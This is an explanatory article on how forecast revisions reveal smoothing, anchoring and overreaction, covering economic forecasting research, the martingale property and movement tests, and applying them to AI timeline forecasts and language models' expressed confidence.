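# What Revision Patterns Reveal About AI Forecasts and Language Models' Confidence

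## Why forecast revisions should be hard to predict

A forecast revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same event or quantity by the same source. If an economist expected 2% inflation for next December and now expects 2.5%, the revision is half a percentage point. Economists have studied revisions since the 1980s because a series of them shows something about how the forecaster handles information, whether or not the forecasts come true. A forecaster who already uses everything they know will revise only in response to news they could not have foreseen, so their future revisions should average zero. If someone else can predict the average direction of the next revision from facts the forecaster already had, the forecaster has probably left some of those facts unused.

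Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, made this idea testable. A forecast is efficient if it uses all the information available when the forecaster made it. Outsiders can't list everything a forecaster knew, but the forecaster certainly knew their own earlier revisions. Nordhaus therefore tested a narrower property, weak efficiency, which requires that nobody can use those earlier revisions to predict later revisions or final errors. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, and to the probabilities that language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) attach to their own answers.

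### Many forecasts of one event

A forecast can be revised only if someone forecasts the same thing more than once. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) used a survey in which the bank Merrill Lynch asked fund managers each month what UK inflation would be in a particular December. The survey collected about 23 monthly forecasts for each December, the first made roughly two years ahead and the last one month ahead. Forecasts of the same target made at different dates are called fixed-event forecasts. In most surveys, the target changes each time. The polling company Gallup, for example, asked every month about inflation twelve months later, so a different answer could reflect either a change of view or the change in target month.

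AI timelines can form a fixed-event series too. Forecasters usually summarise a timeline by its median, the date by which they give a milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, publishes a median for the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved it to November 2027. Both revisions made the date earlier, the first by about a year and a half and the second by about seven months.

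The forecast target was not consistent even within this short series. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that the group had not been clear about whether its earlier dates allowed for government intervention to slow AI down, and it made the new dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. That condition alone can move a median earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focused on a different milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A date for that milestone is informative about the group's outlook, but it does not extend the Automated Coder series.

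Probabilities are easier to handle than dates. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) imagine Abigail, who gives the Republicans a 35% chance of winning the next presidential election. Two shocking revelations raise her estimate to 54% and then 78%, and an economic forecast lowers it to 44%. Her revisions are +19, +24 and −34 percentage points. Judging whether each revision was the right response to the news takes expertise in elections. But they argue that someone who knows nothing about elections can still check whether a collection of such revisions looks rational, because rational updating follows a mathematical pattern.

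### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let $I_t$ stand for everything the forecaster knows at time $t$. The forecaster's probability is the expected value of $Y$ given that knowledge. Tomorrow they will know all of $I_t$ and perhaps something more. So:

$$p_t = E[Y \mid I_t], \qquad p_{t+1} = E[Y \mid I_{t+1}]$$

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid I_t] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid I_{t+1}] \mid I_t\,\big] = E[Y \mid I_t] = p_t$$

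The middle step is the law of iterated expectations, by which today's estimate equals the average of the better-informed estimates one might hold tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value, given everything known now, equals its present value. An efficient forecaster's probabilities form a martingale, as do their expected values for a quantity such as inflation. A median need not follow this rule exactly because it is not an expected value, so the probability that a milestone arrives before a fixed date provides a cleaner test than a median arrival date.

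Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this law *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For a single piece of evidence, he writes the probability of a hypothesis as the average of its probability if the evidence turns up and its probability if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if one result would raise your confidence, the opposite result must lower it, and the less likely result must change it more.

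The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applied this to worry about AI. His example, written long before any GPT-6 existed, concerns somebody who thinks GPT-6 will probably turn out "scary smart" and would worry more about an AI catastrophe if it did. This person puts the catastrophe at 42% today and expects, with 80% probability, to go higher once the model is out. Suppose they would go to 50% if the model is impressive and to 10% if it disappoints. Those numbers fit:

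$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 42\%$$

The revision will be either +8 points, with probability 0.8, or −32 points, with probability 0.2. These contribute +6.4 and −6.4, so the average revision is zero. A rise is four times as likely as a fall, but this is consistent with a martingale, which requires only that the average revision be zero. A symmetric random walk would also require rises and falls to be equally likely.

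If the same person has the same views about what each result would show but says 20% today, the average of their possible future probabilities is still 42%. They can expect to rise by 22 points, and they could make that change now. Carlsmith suspects that public reactions to AI follow this pattern. People stay calm until a new model comes out, become alarmed, and do the same with the next model, although everybody could see that better models were coming. Carlsmith also points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If somebody at 1% gave a 60% chance to being at 2% next year, the average of their possible future probabilities would already be at least 1.2%.

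The proof takes the expectation over the forecaster's own beliefs about tomorrow's news, which matters when an outsider tests the forecasts. A coherent forecaster with a poor model of the world satisfies the equation under their own beliefs, but their forecasts can still drift for years in a direction that better-informed people predicted. Augenblick and Rabin's standard case therefore assumes a coherent forecaster whose starting probability matches the true one. A failed test can mean that the forecaster updated badly, or that they updated correctly from bad assumptions. The rule also allows a run of revisions in one direction for any single event, because it concerns averages over what might have happened.

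### Accuracy, calibration and efficiency

Revisions can look efficient even when the forecasts are not good. Accuracy is how close a forecast is to what happened. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as they say. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster is efficient if they used the information they had.

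*Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. The first says 50% every day, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. To add numbers, suppose the second can tell days with a 90% chance of rain from days with a 10% chance, and that both kinds of day are equally common. Suppose also that a third forecaster can tell them apart but cautiously says 80% and 20%.

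| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | How often it then rains | Calibrated? | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Informed | 90% or 10% | 90% or 10% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Timid | 80% or 20% | 90% or 10% | No | 0.10 |

The timid forecaster is miscalibrated but still far more accurate than the constant one. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes a more extreme case, the sign-reversed forecaster. In the weather example, this forecaster would say 10% whenever the right answer is 90%, and 90% whenever it is 10%. Their Brier score would be a very poor 0.73, but subtracting each forecast from 100% would produce the informed forecaster's record, so the reversed forecasts contain the same information.

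Efficiency is harder to judge from a table because it depends on what the forecaster could have known. If rain is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, forecasting a 50% chance every day is efficient, and 0.25 is the best achievable score. If the forecaster had satellite pictures that helped predict rain, the same forecasts with the same score would be inefficient. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) states that a forecast is calibrated if and only if it equals the expected outcome given some set of information, which may leave out some of what the forecaster knows.

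Tests based on revisions have the same blind spot. The constant forecaster never revises, so there is nothing to predict. A forecaster who reads all the news a month late but interprets it perfectly is calibrated, and their past revisions do not help to predict their next one. Only someone who had read this month's news could predict it. A forecaster who passes a test of weak efficiency may still be lazy or out of date, so failing the test is more informative than passing it.

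### Smoothing, anchoring and overreaction

Carlsmith's worrier can also illustrate how forecasting can go wrong. The new model turns out to be impressive, so the evidence now supports 50%, up from 42%. No further news arrives for some time.

Smoothing means moving only part of the way from one's previous forecast to what the evidence now supports. A forecaster who smooths might go from 42% to 46%, then 48%, then 49%. The revisions are +4, +2 and +1, all in the same direction, even though no new evidence arrived after the first. Smoothing therefore makes the autocorrelation of revisions, the correlation between each revision and the one before it, positive. Bakhshi and colleagues describe efficient forecasts as following a spiky path to the outcome on a chart, and smoothed forecasts as following a smooth one.

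Overreaction means moving further than the evidence supports. The overreactor jumps from 42% to 60% and later settles back to 50%, for revisions of +18 and −10 points. The autocorrelation is negative because changes tend to reverse, but the sign depends on the correction coming soon. Augenblick and Rabin note that autocorrelation detects overreaction well when the person corrects it in the following period, but poorly when the person simply gives every new signal too much weight.

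A forecaster who anchors gives too much weight to some reference number. If that number is their own previous forecast, anchoring produces the same pattern of revisions as smoothing, so revisions alone cannot separate the two. A fixed outside number, such as a consensus or a much-quoted date, produces a different pattern. If the worrier splits the difference between the evidence and a consensus of 30%, they say 36% before the release and 40% after it. This 4-point revision is half the proper size, but no delayed second step follows, so one revision need not predict the next. The anchor can still be detected because, on average, the truth lies further from the consensus than the forecast does.

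These labels describe responses to particular pieces of evidence more than they describe people. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Such a forecaster might make too much of each minor product launch and too little of a real breakthrough. These two errors could partly cancel out when all of the forecaster's revisions are pooled.

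### What revisions can show before the outcome is known

The usual way to grade a forecaster is to wait and compare the forecasts with what happened. For AI timelines, that can take decades. In August 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the median arrival date for the Automated Coder at January 2030 but gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Even when a milestone arrives, it is only one outcome, which is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill.

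Revisions arrive before the outcome. Bakhshi and colleagues show that a forecast's error equals the sum of all later revisions, counting the known outcome as the last forecast. When Kokotajlo's median moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, those seven months became the first part of the April forecast's error, which later revisions may enlarge or cancel. If a forecaster's revisions are predictable, the errors are therefore partly predictable too, and one can notice this years before the event.

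*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compares the confidence expressed in a language model's first output with the confidence expressed after extended reasoning. Testing the martingale property requires no answer key, so the study can include questions that will never have an outcome, such as disputes about values, alongside forecasts of events. The paper uses "belief" to mean only the confidence expressed in the output.

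Revisions to forecasts about AI come from several sources. Individual forecasters publish new dates, sometimes every quarter. Surveys of AI researchers repeat their questions after a year or more, often with different respondents, so a change between surveys may not mean that anyone revised a forecast. On platforms such as Metaculus, the community prediction, which aggregates users' forecasts, can change daily. Language models can generate thousands of before-and-after pairs of estimates in an afternoon, including estimates of their own abilities. The sources that attract the most public interest tend to provide the least data. Nobody appears to have published a formal test of revision efficiency on AI timelines, and a forecaster with two or three recorded revisions provides very little data for one.

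## Testing whether one revision predicts the next

Nordhaus split weak efficiency into two propositions: past revisions predict neither the next revision nor the final error. Anyone with a record of old forecasts can check both by regression. Let $f_t$ be the forecast at date $t$, $y$ the eventual outcome and $r_t = f_t - f_{t-1}$ the latest revision:

$$r_t = a + b\,r_{t-1} + u_t$$

$$y - f_t = c + d\,r_t + v_t$$

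For an efficient forecaster, all four coefficients are zero. If $b$ is 0.4, a forecaster who brings a date forward by ten months will, on average, bring it forward by another four at the next update. The intercept $a$ measures steady drift. A forecaster whose date slips by three months at every update, regardless of the previous revision, has an $a$ of three months and a $b$ of zero.

The slope $d$ measures how far the latest revision fell short. If $c$ is zero, the best guess at the outcome is $f_{t-1} + (1+d)\,r_t$. A $d$ of 0.5 means the forecaster should have moved the forecast 50% further, and a $d$ of −0.2 means they should have moved it 20% less. If $d$ is below −1, they moved it in the wrong direction.

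Nordhaus tested macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, and 50 of the 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions. If the forecasts had been efficient, roughly half of the correlations should have been negative. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier found similar evidence in about 1,200 adjustments to the forecasts of four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. The forecasters incorporated news slowly, which suggested that they dislike large, sudden changes.

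*Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) uses the revision regression for forecasts of economic growth because statistical offices keep revising their growth figures, and computing a forecast error would require choosing which figure to treat as the outcome.

The revision regression can also be much more precise, because the next revision contains only one period's news, while the final error contains every surprise between the forecast and the event. If a forecaster smooths, the event is 20 quarters away, and equal amounts of news arrive each quarter, the error regression needs about 20 times as many observations to match the revision regression.

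Revisions can falsely appear to predict each other if they cover overlapping periods. Dovern and colleagues had monthly forecasts but computed changes over three months, because many forecasters update only quarterly and monthly changes would have included too many zeros. They compared each three-month change with the one before it, so the periods didn't overlap. If they had compared January-to-April with February-to-May, the two changes would have shared two months of news, and even a perfectly efficient forecaster would have shown a correlation of about two thirds.

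### Pooling short series

Four forecasts of one event give three revisions and only two pairs of neighbouring revisions, too few for a useful regression. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling a forecaster's pairs across events. This assumes that the forecaster handles news in the same way for every event, so a single slope can be estimated from all the pairs.

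Pooling adds less information than the number of pairs suggests. Someone who revises dates for five AI milestones in one afternoon, after an impressive model release, has probably reacted to the same news five times. Dovern and colleagues found an extreme case in forecasts made in December 2008 for growth in 2009, which reflected the financial crisis that followed the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Including those forecasts pushed one estimate of the weight on old forecasts above 1, which no theory of slow updating allows. Dovern and colleagues left them out of their main results.

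Pooling forecasters can create a correlation that is absent from each forecaster's own record. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, describe how this happens in the error regression. A permanent optimist keeps getting bad news and revising down, but their forecasts still end up too high, so their revisions and errors are both negative. When optimists and pessimists are in one regression, revisions appear to predict errors in the direction of underreaction, even if everybody responds to each piece of news correctly. Giving each forecaster a separate intercept largely removes the problem but introduces other biases when each series is short.

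### The trace that smoothing leaves

Let $x_t$ be the forecast that the evidence supports at date $t$. It changes only when news arrives, so its changes are unpredictable. A forecaster who smooths keeps a weight $\lambda$ on their old forecast and puts the rest on the evidence:

$$f_t = \lambda f_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,x_t$$

Subtracting the same equation for the previous date gives

$$r_t = \lambda\, r_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

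The last term is news, which the previous revision cannot predict. The slope in the revision regression is therefore $\lambda$ itself, and so is the autocorrelation if the amount of news stays roughly constant. Rearranging the smoothing equation also shows what the forecaster would have said without smoothing:

$$x_t = f_t + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\, r_t$$

Suppose a forecaster with $\lambda = 0.5$ has long said that a milestone will arrive in 2050. New evidence then supports 2040, and nothing else happens. With this $\lambda$, the revision's coefficient is 1, so adding the latest revision a second time corrects the forecast.

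| Update | Evidence supports | Forecaster says | Revision (years) | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2050 | 2050 | – | – |
| First | 2040 | 2045 | −5 | 2040 |
| Second | 2040 | 2042.5 | −2.5 | 2040 |
| Third | 2040 | 2041.25 | −1.25 | 2040 |

The correction also works if more news arrives. If the evidence had moved back to 2044 before the second update, the forecaster would have said 2044.5, a revision of −0.5, and the corrected forecast would have been 2044.

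This correction requires knowing $\lambda$, though. If a forecaster doesn't smooth and moves to 2045 because the evidence supports it, the "corrected" date would be five years too early. Assuming $\lambda$ is 0.8 would make the factor 4, and the first update would then imply 2025. The correction also magnifies any random error in the latest report, doubling it when $\lambda$ is 0.5. It makes sense for a forecaster with a long record of smoothing but very little sense for one with only three published dates.

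### Noise, overreaction and fixed anchors

Forecasters don't report their views perfectly. They round, they answer a slightly different question from last time, or they pick a number in a hurry. Suppose that each report equals $x_t$ plus a random error that has gone by the next report. An error that makes today's forecast two years too late pushes today's revision up by two years and the next one down by two. Revisions then tend to reverse:

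$$\text{autocorrelation} = -\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_x^2 + 2\sigma_n^2}$$

Here $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the reporting error and $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the news. If they are equal, the autocorrelation is −1/3, and it cannot fall below −1/2.

Noise can therefore hide smoothing. If a typical quarter's news moves the date supported by the evidence by 12 months, reporting errors of about five months are enough to lower the autocorrelation of the $\lambda = 0.5$ forecaster's revisions from 0.5 to zero. This forecaster would then look efficient on the standard test. Comparing each revision with the one before last would still reveal the smoothing, because those two revisions share no reporting errors. But their correlation is only about 0.13 in this example, so detecting it takes a lot of data.

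Overreaction and reporting noise can produce the same autocorrelation of revisions and the same slope in the error regression. If a forecaster exaggerates each piece of news by half and corrects the exaggeration at the next update, both are −0.3. Both are also −0.3 if the forecaster doesn't overreact but their reports contain noise with three quarters of the variance of the news.

A fixed anchor leaves no trace in the revision regression. Let the forecaster put a constant weight $w$ on some number $A$ that never changes:

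$$f_t = wA + (1-w)\,x_t \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r_t = (1-w)(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

Each revision is a fixed share of the latest change in the evidence. If $A$ is 2060, $w$ is 0.5 and the evidence moves from 2050 to 2040, this forecaster moves from 2055 to 2050 and stays there until the evidence changes again. The smoother's first revision was also −5 years, so we can't distinguish the two forecasters until the next update.

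The anchor shows up when the outcome is known:

$$y - f_t = \frac{w}{1-w}\,(f_t - A) + \text{later news}$$

In the example, the forecast is ten years earlier than the anchor and the slope is 1, so the expected error is −10 years. Correcting the forecast for that error gives 2040. A researcher doesn't have to guess the anchor in advance. Regressing errors on forecasts gives a slope and an intercept, and the anchor is minus the intercept divided by the slope.

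| Behaviour | Slope of revision on previous revision | Slope of error on latest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothing with weight λ | λ | λ/(1−λ) |
| Reporting noise | Between −0.5 and 0 | Between −0.5 and 0 |
| Overreaction, corrected at the next update | Between −0.5 and 0 | Between −0.5 and 0 |
| Fixed anchor with weight w | 0 | w/(1−w) |

The last row is possible because the final error is the sum of all later revisions, including the jump from the last forecast to the outcome. With a fixed anchor, the whole correction comes in that jump. An anchored forecaster can therefore pass the revision test for decades, as long as the milestone hasn't arrived.

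For forecasts with known outcomes, Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, regressed outcomes on forecasts, which gives the same information as regressing errors on forecasts. The data came from the 50 most frequent respondents to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1990 and 2017. Correcting each person's forecasts using only the forecasts and outcomes available at the time considerably weakened the evidence that some forecasters were persistently more accurate than others. Part of the apparent difference in skill therefore came from inefficient use of information.

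### Why an average can lag when its members do not

Most published forecasts of the economy, and many forecasts about AI, are group averages. Suppose 100 forecasters all say 2050 when the evidence for 2040 comes out. Half of them read it in the first quarter and move straight to 2040, and half of the rest do the same in the next quarter. The average goes from 2050 to 2045 to 2042.5, exactly like the lone smoother's forecast, although each person who moved made only one revision, of ten years. Economists call this model sticky information.

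In the noisy-information model, forecasters always pay attention, but each sees only a noisy signal of the evidence. They sensibly keep some weight on their old forecasts because their own signals might be wrong. Averaging the signals across the group cancels most of the errors, so together the signals justify a larger revision than any one of them does. But no forecaster sees all the signals, so the average forecast moves too little.

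Coibion and Gorodnichenko built a test on these two models in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). In both, the average forecast follows the smoothing equation, so regressing the average error on the average revision gives a slope of $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. In the sticky model, $\lambda$ is the share of people who don't update in a given period. In the noisy model, it is the weight each person keeps on their old forecast.

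In the working-paper version, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) applied the test to average US inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1969–2010. The slope was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, so the average forecast should have moved more than twice as far as it did. The implied $\lambda$ of 0.55 means either that forecasters updated every six to seven months or that they gave new information less than half the weight. According to Bordalo and colleagues, the published version reports a slope of 1.2 for inflation and an average slope of about 0.7 across 13 economic variables, eight of which had significantly positive slopes.

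Coibion and Gorodnichenko also checked whether slow updating explained other known forecasting failures. Past inflation, interest rates and oil prices had each helped to predict the average error, but none of the three was still statistically significant once the regression included the latest revision. Unemployment remained significant, so the two models don't fully explain the predictable errors. They also cite Crowe's calculation that adjusting consensus forecasts for the latest revision would have cut their mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009, which is a small gain given how powerful the correction looks in the 2050 example.

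Dovern and colleagues compared average and individual growth forecasts, using 188,639 individual forecasts for 36 countries that the company Consensus Economics collected from 1989 onwards. At the shortest horizon, the slope of one revision on the previous one was 0.40 for average forecasts and 0.20 for individual ones, so about half of the apparent smoothing came from averaging. Between 80% and 90% of forecasters changed their forecast at least once every three months. Given how slowly the average moved, sticky information would imply far less frequent updating, so noisy information fits these counts better.

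On a forecasting platform, an aggregate that still includes users' outdated forecasts can lag for the same reason as the group of 100.

### Individuals who overreact

If noisy information were the full explanation, an individual's own revisions would not predict their errors. Bordalo and colleagues ran the error regression on individual forecasts as well as on averages, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of about 40 major financial institutions. Their 22 series covered growth, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and other variables, mostly from the 1980s or earlier to 2016, and the forecasts were for about a year ahead.

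For the averages, the slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series and significantly so, at the 5% level, in nine. For individuals, it was negative in 14 and significantly so in eight. When each forecaster had a separate intercept, the individual slopes were negative in 16 series and significantly negative in 12. These are some of their estimates from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with the individual results from the version without separate intercepts:

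| Forecast | Slope for the average | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

For nominal GDP, the average forecast should have moved 56% further, while the typical individual forecast should have moved 22% less. This can happen because each forecaster overreacts to their own signal but doesn't react at all to signals that only other people saw. When the forecasts are averaged, the missing reactions can outweigh the overreactions, so the average moves too little. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that individuals react to news about 50% more strongly than they should. Their theory is that good news brings good outcomes to mind too easily, so forecasters give them too much weight, and that bad news does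 the same for bad outcomes.

Reporting noise would also produce negative slopes. To test for this, the error for one quarter was regressed on the revision for a different quarter, so that the two would not share the same reporting error. The slopes were still strongly negative, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the overreaction, although a forecaster who is careless about one quarter may be careless about the next in the same way.

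Other researchers disagree about individuals. Jeff Fuhrer, using partly the same survey data, found that individuals significantly underreact to news, smooth their revisions and appear to anchor to the long-run average or another salient number. Clements (2022) notes Fuhrer's argument that the negative slope on revisions doesn't prove overreaction, because the level of the forecast predicts the error. Dovern and colleagues found a positive slope for individuals, which also points to smoothing. The findings could be compatible if revisions continue in one direction for a while and then reverse before the outcome, but none of these papers shows that this happens.

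Language models can overreact in the same test. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the open model Qwen3-32B forecast artificial number series, and the slope of its errors on its revisions ranged from −0.46 to −0.26.

### Reasons to report something other than one's belief

All of these tests use what forecasters report, which may differ from what they believe. Coibion and Gorodnichenko give a simple model of a forecaster who knows the right answer but doesn't want to look inconsistent. This person chooses $f_t$ to minimise the expected squared error plus a penalty for changing their mind:

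$$E\big[(y - f_t)^2\big] + \alpha\,(f_t - f_{t-1})^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $x_t - f_t = \alpha\, r_t$. This is the correction formula again, with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. A forecaster who minds an inconsistency as much as an error of the same size has $\alpha = 1$ and moves halfway, from 2050 to 2045. We cannot use regressions to distinguish this forecaster from one who honestly gives old views too much weight.

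Another approach is to study people with less reputation to protect. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar sluggishness in consumers' inflation expectations and in those implied by financial markets, and concluded that reputation is unlikely to drive their results. Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014), in *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, studied the growth, inflation and unemployment forecasts that staff at the US Federal Reserve prepare for its policymakers, which the public sees only about five years later. They found no significant sign of smoothing for any variable at any horizon from 1975 to 2008, and the few significant slopes were negative. This is consistent with forecasters smoothing partly because the public is watching, but the Fed's staff differ from other forecasters in many other ways, including their resources.

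Forecasters may also exaggerate to get attention. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) describes forecasting as a contest in which the most accurate forecaster gets most of the attention. Someone who is right along with many others gets little, so forecasters can benefit from exaggerating their private information to stand out. Bordalo and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because they also found overreaction in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose respondents are anonymous.

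Gemmi and Valchev (2026), in *Biased surveys*, give incentives a larger role, having found that professional forecasters exaggerate their beliefs and that the bias disappears in forecasts made without strategic incentives. They also report in their working paper that individuals overreact to private information and underreact to public information. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, instead attribute the biases to an honest mistake in which forecasters underestimate how noisy their private information is.

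Forecasters who publish AI timelines under their own names face both temptations. Moving a well-known date by ten years in one update invites criticism for having been wrong, while a date close to everyone else's attracts little notice. Any claim about which temptation is stronger would be conjecture, and the answer may differ between a researcher with a famous prediction and an anonymous survey respondent.

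$\lambda$ may also change over time, so an estimate from one period may not apply to another. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, an article on joint work with the economist Roman Frydman, reports that the relationship between inflation errors and revisions changed between 1970 and 2021. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that average forecasts became less sluggish a few quarters into a recession and were barely sluggish shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If AI forecasters behave similarly, a correction estimated in quiet years would overshoot after a major breakthrough.

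## Testing whether probabilities move too much or too little

Suppose a forecaster's probability for an event swings between 30% and 70% all year. Each swing implies that important news arrived, yet the forecaster ends the year as unsure as they began. Important news should make people more certain on average, and Augenblick and Rabin based their test of a forecaster's probabilities on this idea.

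### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Movement is the sum of squared changes in the stated probability. Uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is its fall between two dates:

$$\text{movement} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2, \qquad \text{uncertainty reduction} = p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)$$

Squaring gives large changes more weight. A single 10-point change adds 0.01 to movement, while ten 1-point steps add only 0.001. Adding up absolute changes wouldn't work, because many tiny changes can make the total arbitrarily large even for a perfect reasoner.

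The two quantities are equal on average for a Bayesian, someone who updates exactly as probability theory requires. For a single period, subtracting uncertainty reduction from movement gives

$$(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 - \big[p_t(1-p_t) - p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\big] = (1-2p_t)(p_{t+1}-p_t)$$

The forecaster already knows $p_t$, so the first factor on the right does not depend on tomorrow's news. The second factor is the revision, which averages zero for a martingale. Their product therefore averages zero, and so does its sum over any number of periods. If the series runs until the outcome is known, the final uncertainty is zero and expected movement equals the starting uncertainty, $p_0(1-p_0)$, regardless of how the news arrives.

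Augenblick and Rabin's example is somebody who watches two fair coin tosses and states the probability that both will be heads.

| Tosses | Stated probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so expected movement is 3/16, which equals 25% × 75%. The rule concerns the average, so movement in a single series can be well above or below that value, and none of the four sequences has a movement of exactly 3/16.

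Abigail's probability of a Republican victory went from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. Her total movement is 0.21, while her uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.228 to 0.246. That looks like too much movement, but one election is weak evidence. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. A forecaster would have to swing between 30% and 70% thirteen times to exceed that.

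A single series of forecasts cannot show that someone moves too little. For example, if a politician has a 50% chance of winning and can lose only by making a gaffe, each day without one raises the probability slightly. If the campaign lasts 100 days and the gaffe never comes, total movement is only about 0.003, even though every update was correct. The expected total is 0.25 because movement is much larger in campaigns where the gaffe happens.

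### One equation, many tests

The proof used only one fact about $1-2p_t$, namely that the forecaster knew it before the news arrived. Any other function $f$ of past beliefs would do as well:

$$E\big[f(p_0, p_1, \dots, p_t)\,(p_{t+1}-p_t)\big] = 0$$

Every test of the martingale property that uses only the forecasts amounts to a choice of $f$.

| Function of past beliefs | What the test detects | What it can miss |
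|---|---|---|
| A constant | Steady drift up or down | Errors that raise the probability as often as they lower it |
| The latest change, $p_t - p_{t-1}$ | Changes that continue or reverse at the next update | Reversals that take more than one period |
| Distance from 50%, $1-2p_t$ | Movement towards or away from 50% | Any error in updating from exactly 50% |
| Starting belief, measured from its average | Changes that depend on where the forecaster began | Drift of the same size from every starting belief |

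The second row is the autocorrelation test, which is closely related to the regression of revisions on revisions. The third is the movement test. The Martingale Score for language models belongs in the fourth. When there is only one forecast before the news and one after it, the third and fourth rows differ only in their reference point, which is 50% in the third and the average starting belief in the fourth.

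Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with mild biases who received a series of signals, each pointing the right way 75% of the time. With 100 series, the movement test detected overreaction, underreaction and neglect of earlier evidence 62% to 70% of the time, while the autocorrelation test detected them 14% to 24% of the time. With only ten series, the movement test's detection rate fell to between 9% and 13%, not far above its 5% false-alarm rate. The ranking changes for other errors. When a simulated forecaster updated correctly but started at 60% instead of 50%, the movement test almost never detected the error, while the drift test detected it about half the time.

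The movement test also doesn't depend on how often people report. If a forecaster's probability is a martingale from day to day, it is also one from month to month. A forecaster who misses some of the news can therefore pass, just as in tests of weak efficiency. A forecaster who forgets everything except the latest signal fails, even if each forecast is perfectly calibrated, because their probability keeps jumping without settling.

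### Which biases raise movement and which lower it

Augenblick and Rabin describe four biases with one formula. It uses odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus that probability, so that 20% becomes 1/4:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{strength of the signal})^{\beta}$$

The strength of the signal is how many times more likely the signal is if the event will happen than if it won't. A Bayesian has $\alpha = \beta = 1$. An $\alpha$ below 1 means people give too little weight to what they already knew (base-rate neglect), while an $\alpha$ above 1 means they give it too much, which counts as confirmation bias in the model. People overreact to the signal if $\beta$ is above 1 and underreact if it is below 1.

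In their example, the forecaster correctly starts at 20% and sees one signal that is correct 80% of the time. The last two columns are calculated from the probabilities in the other two, given that the favourable signal appears 32% of the time.

| Bias | After a favourable signal | After an unfavourable signal | Expected movement | Expected uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.9% | 0.042 | 0.042 |
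| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | 67% | 11% | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 80% | 1.5% | 0.138 | 0.098 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 20% | 1.5% | 0.023 | 0.098 |
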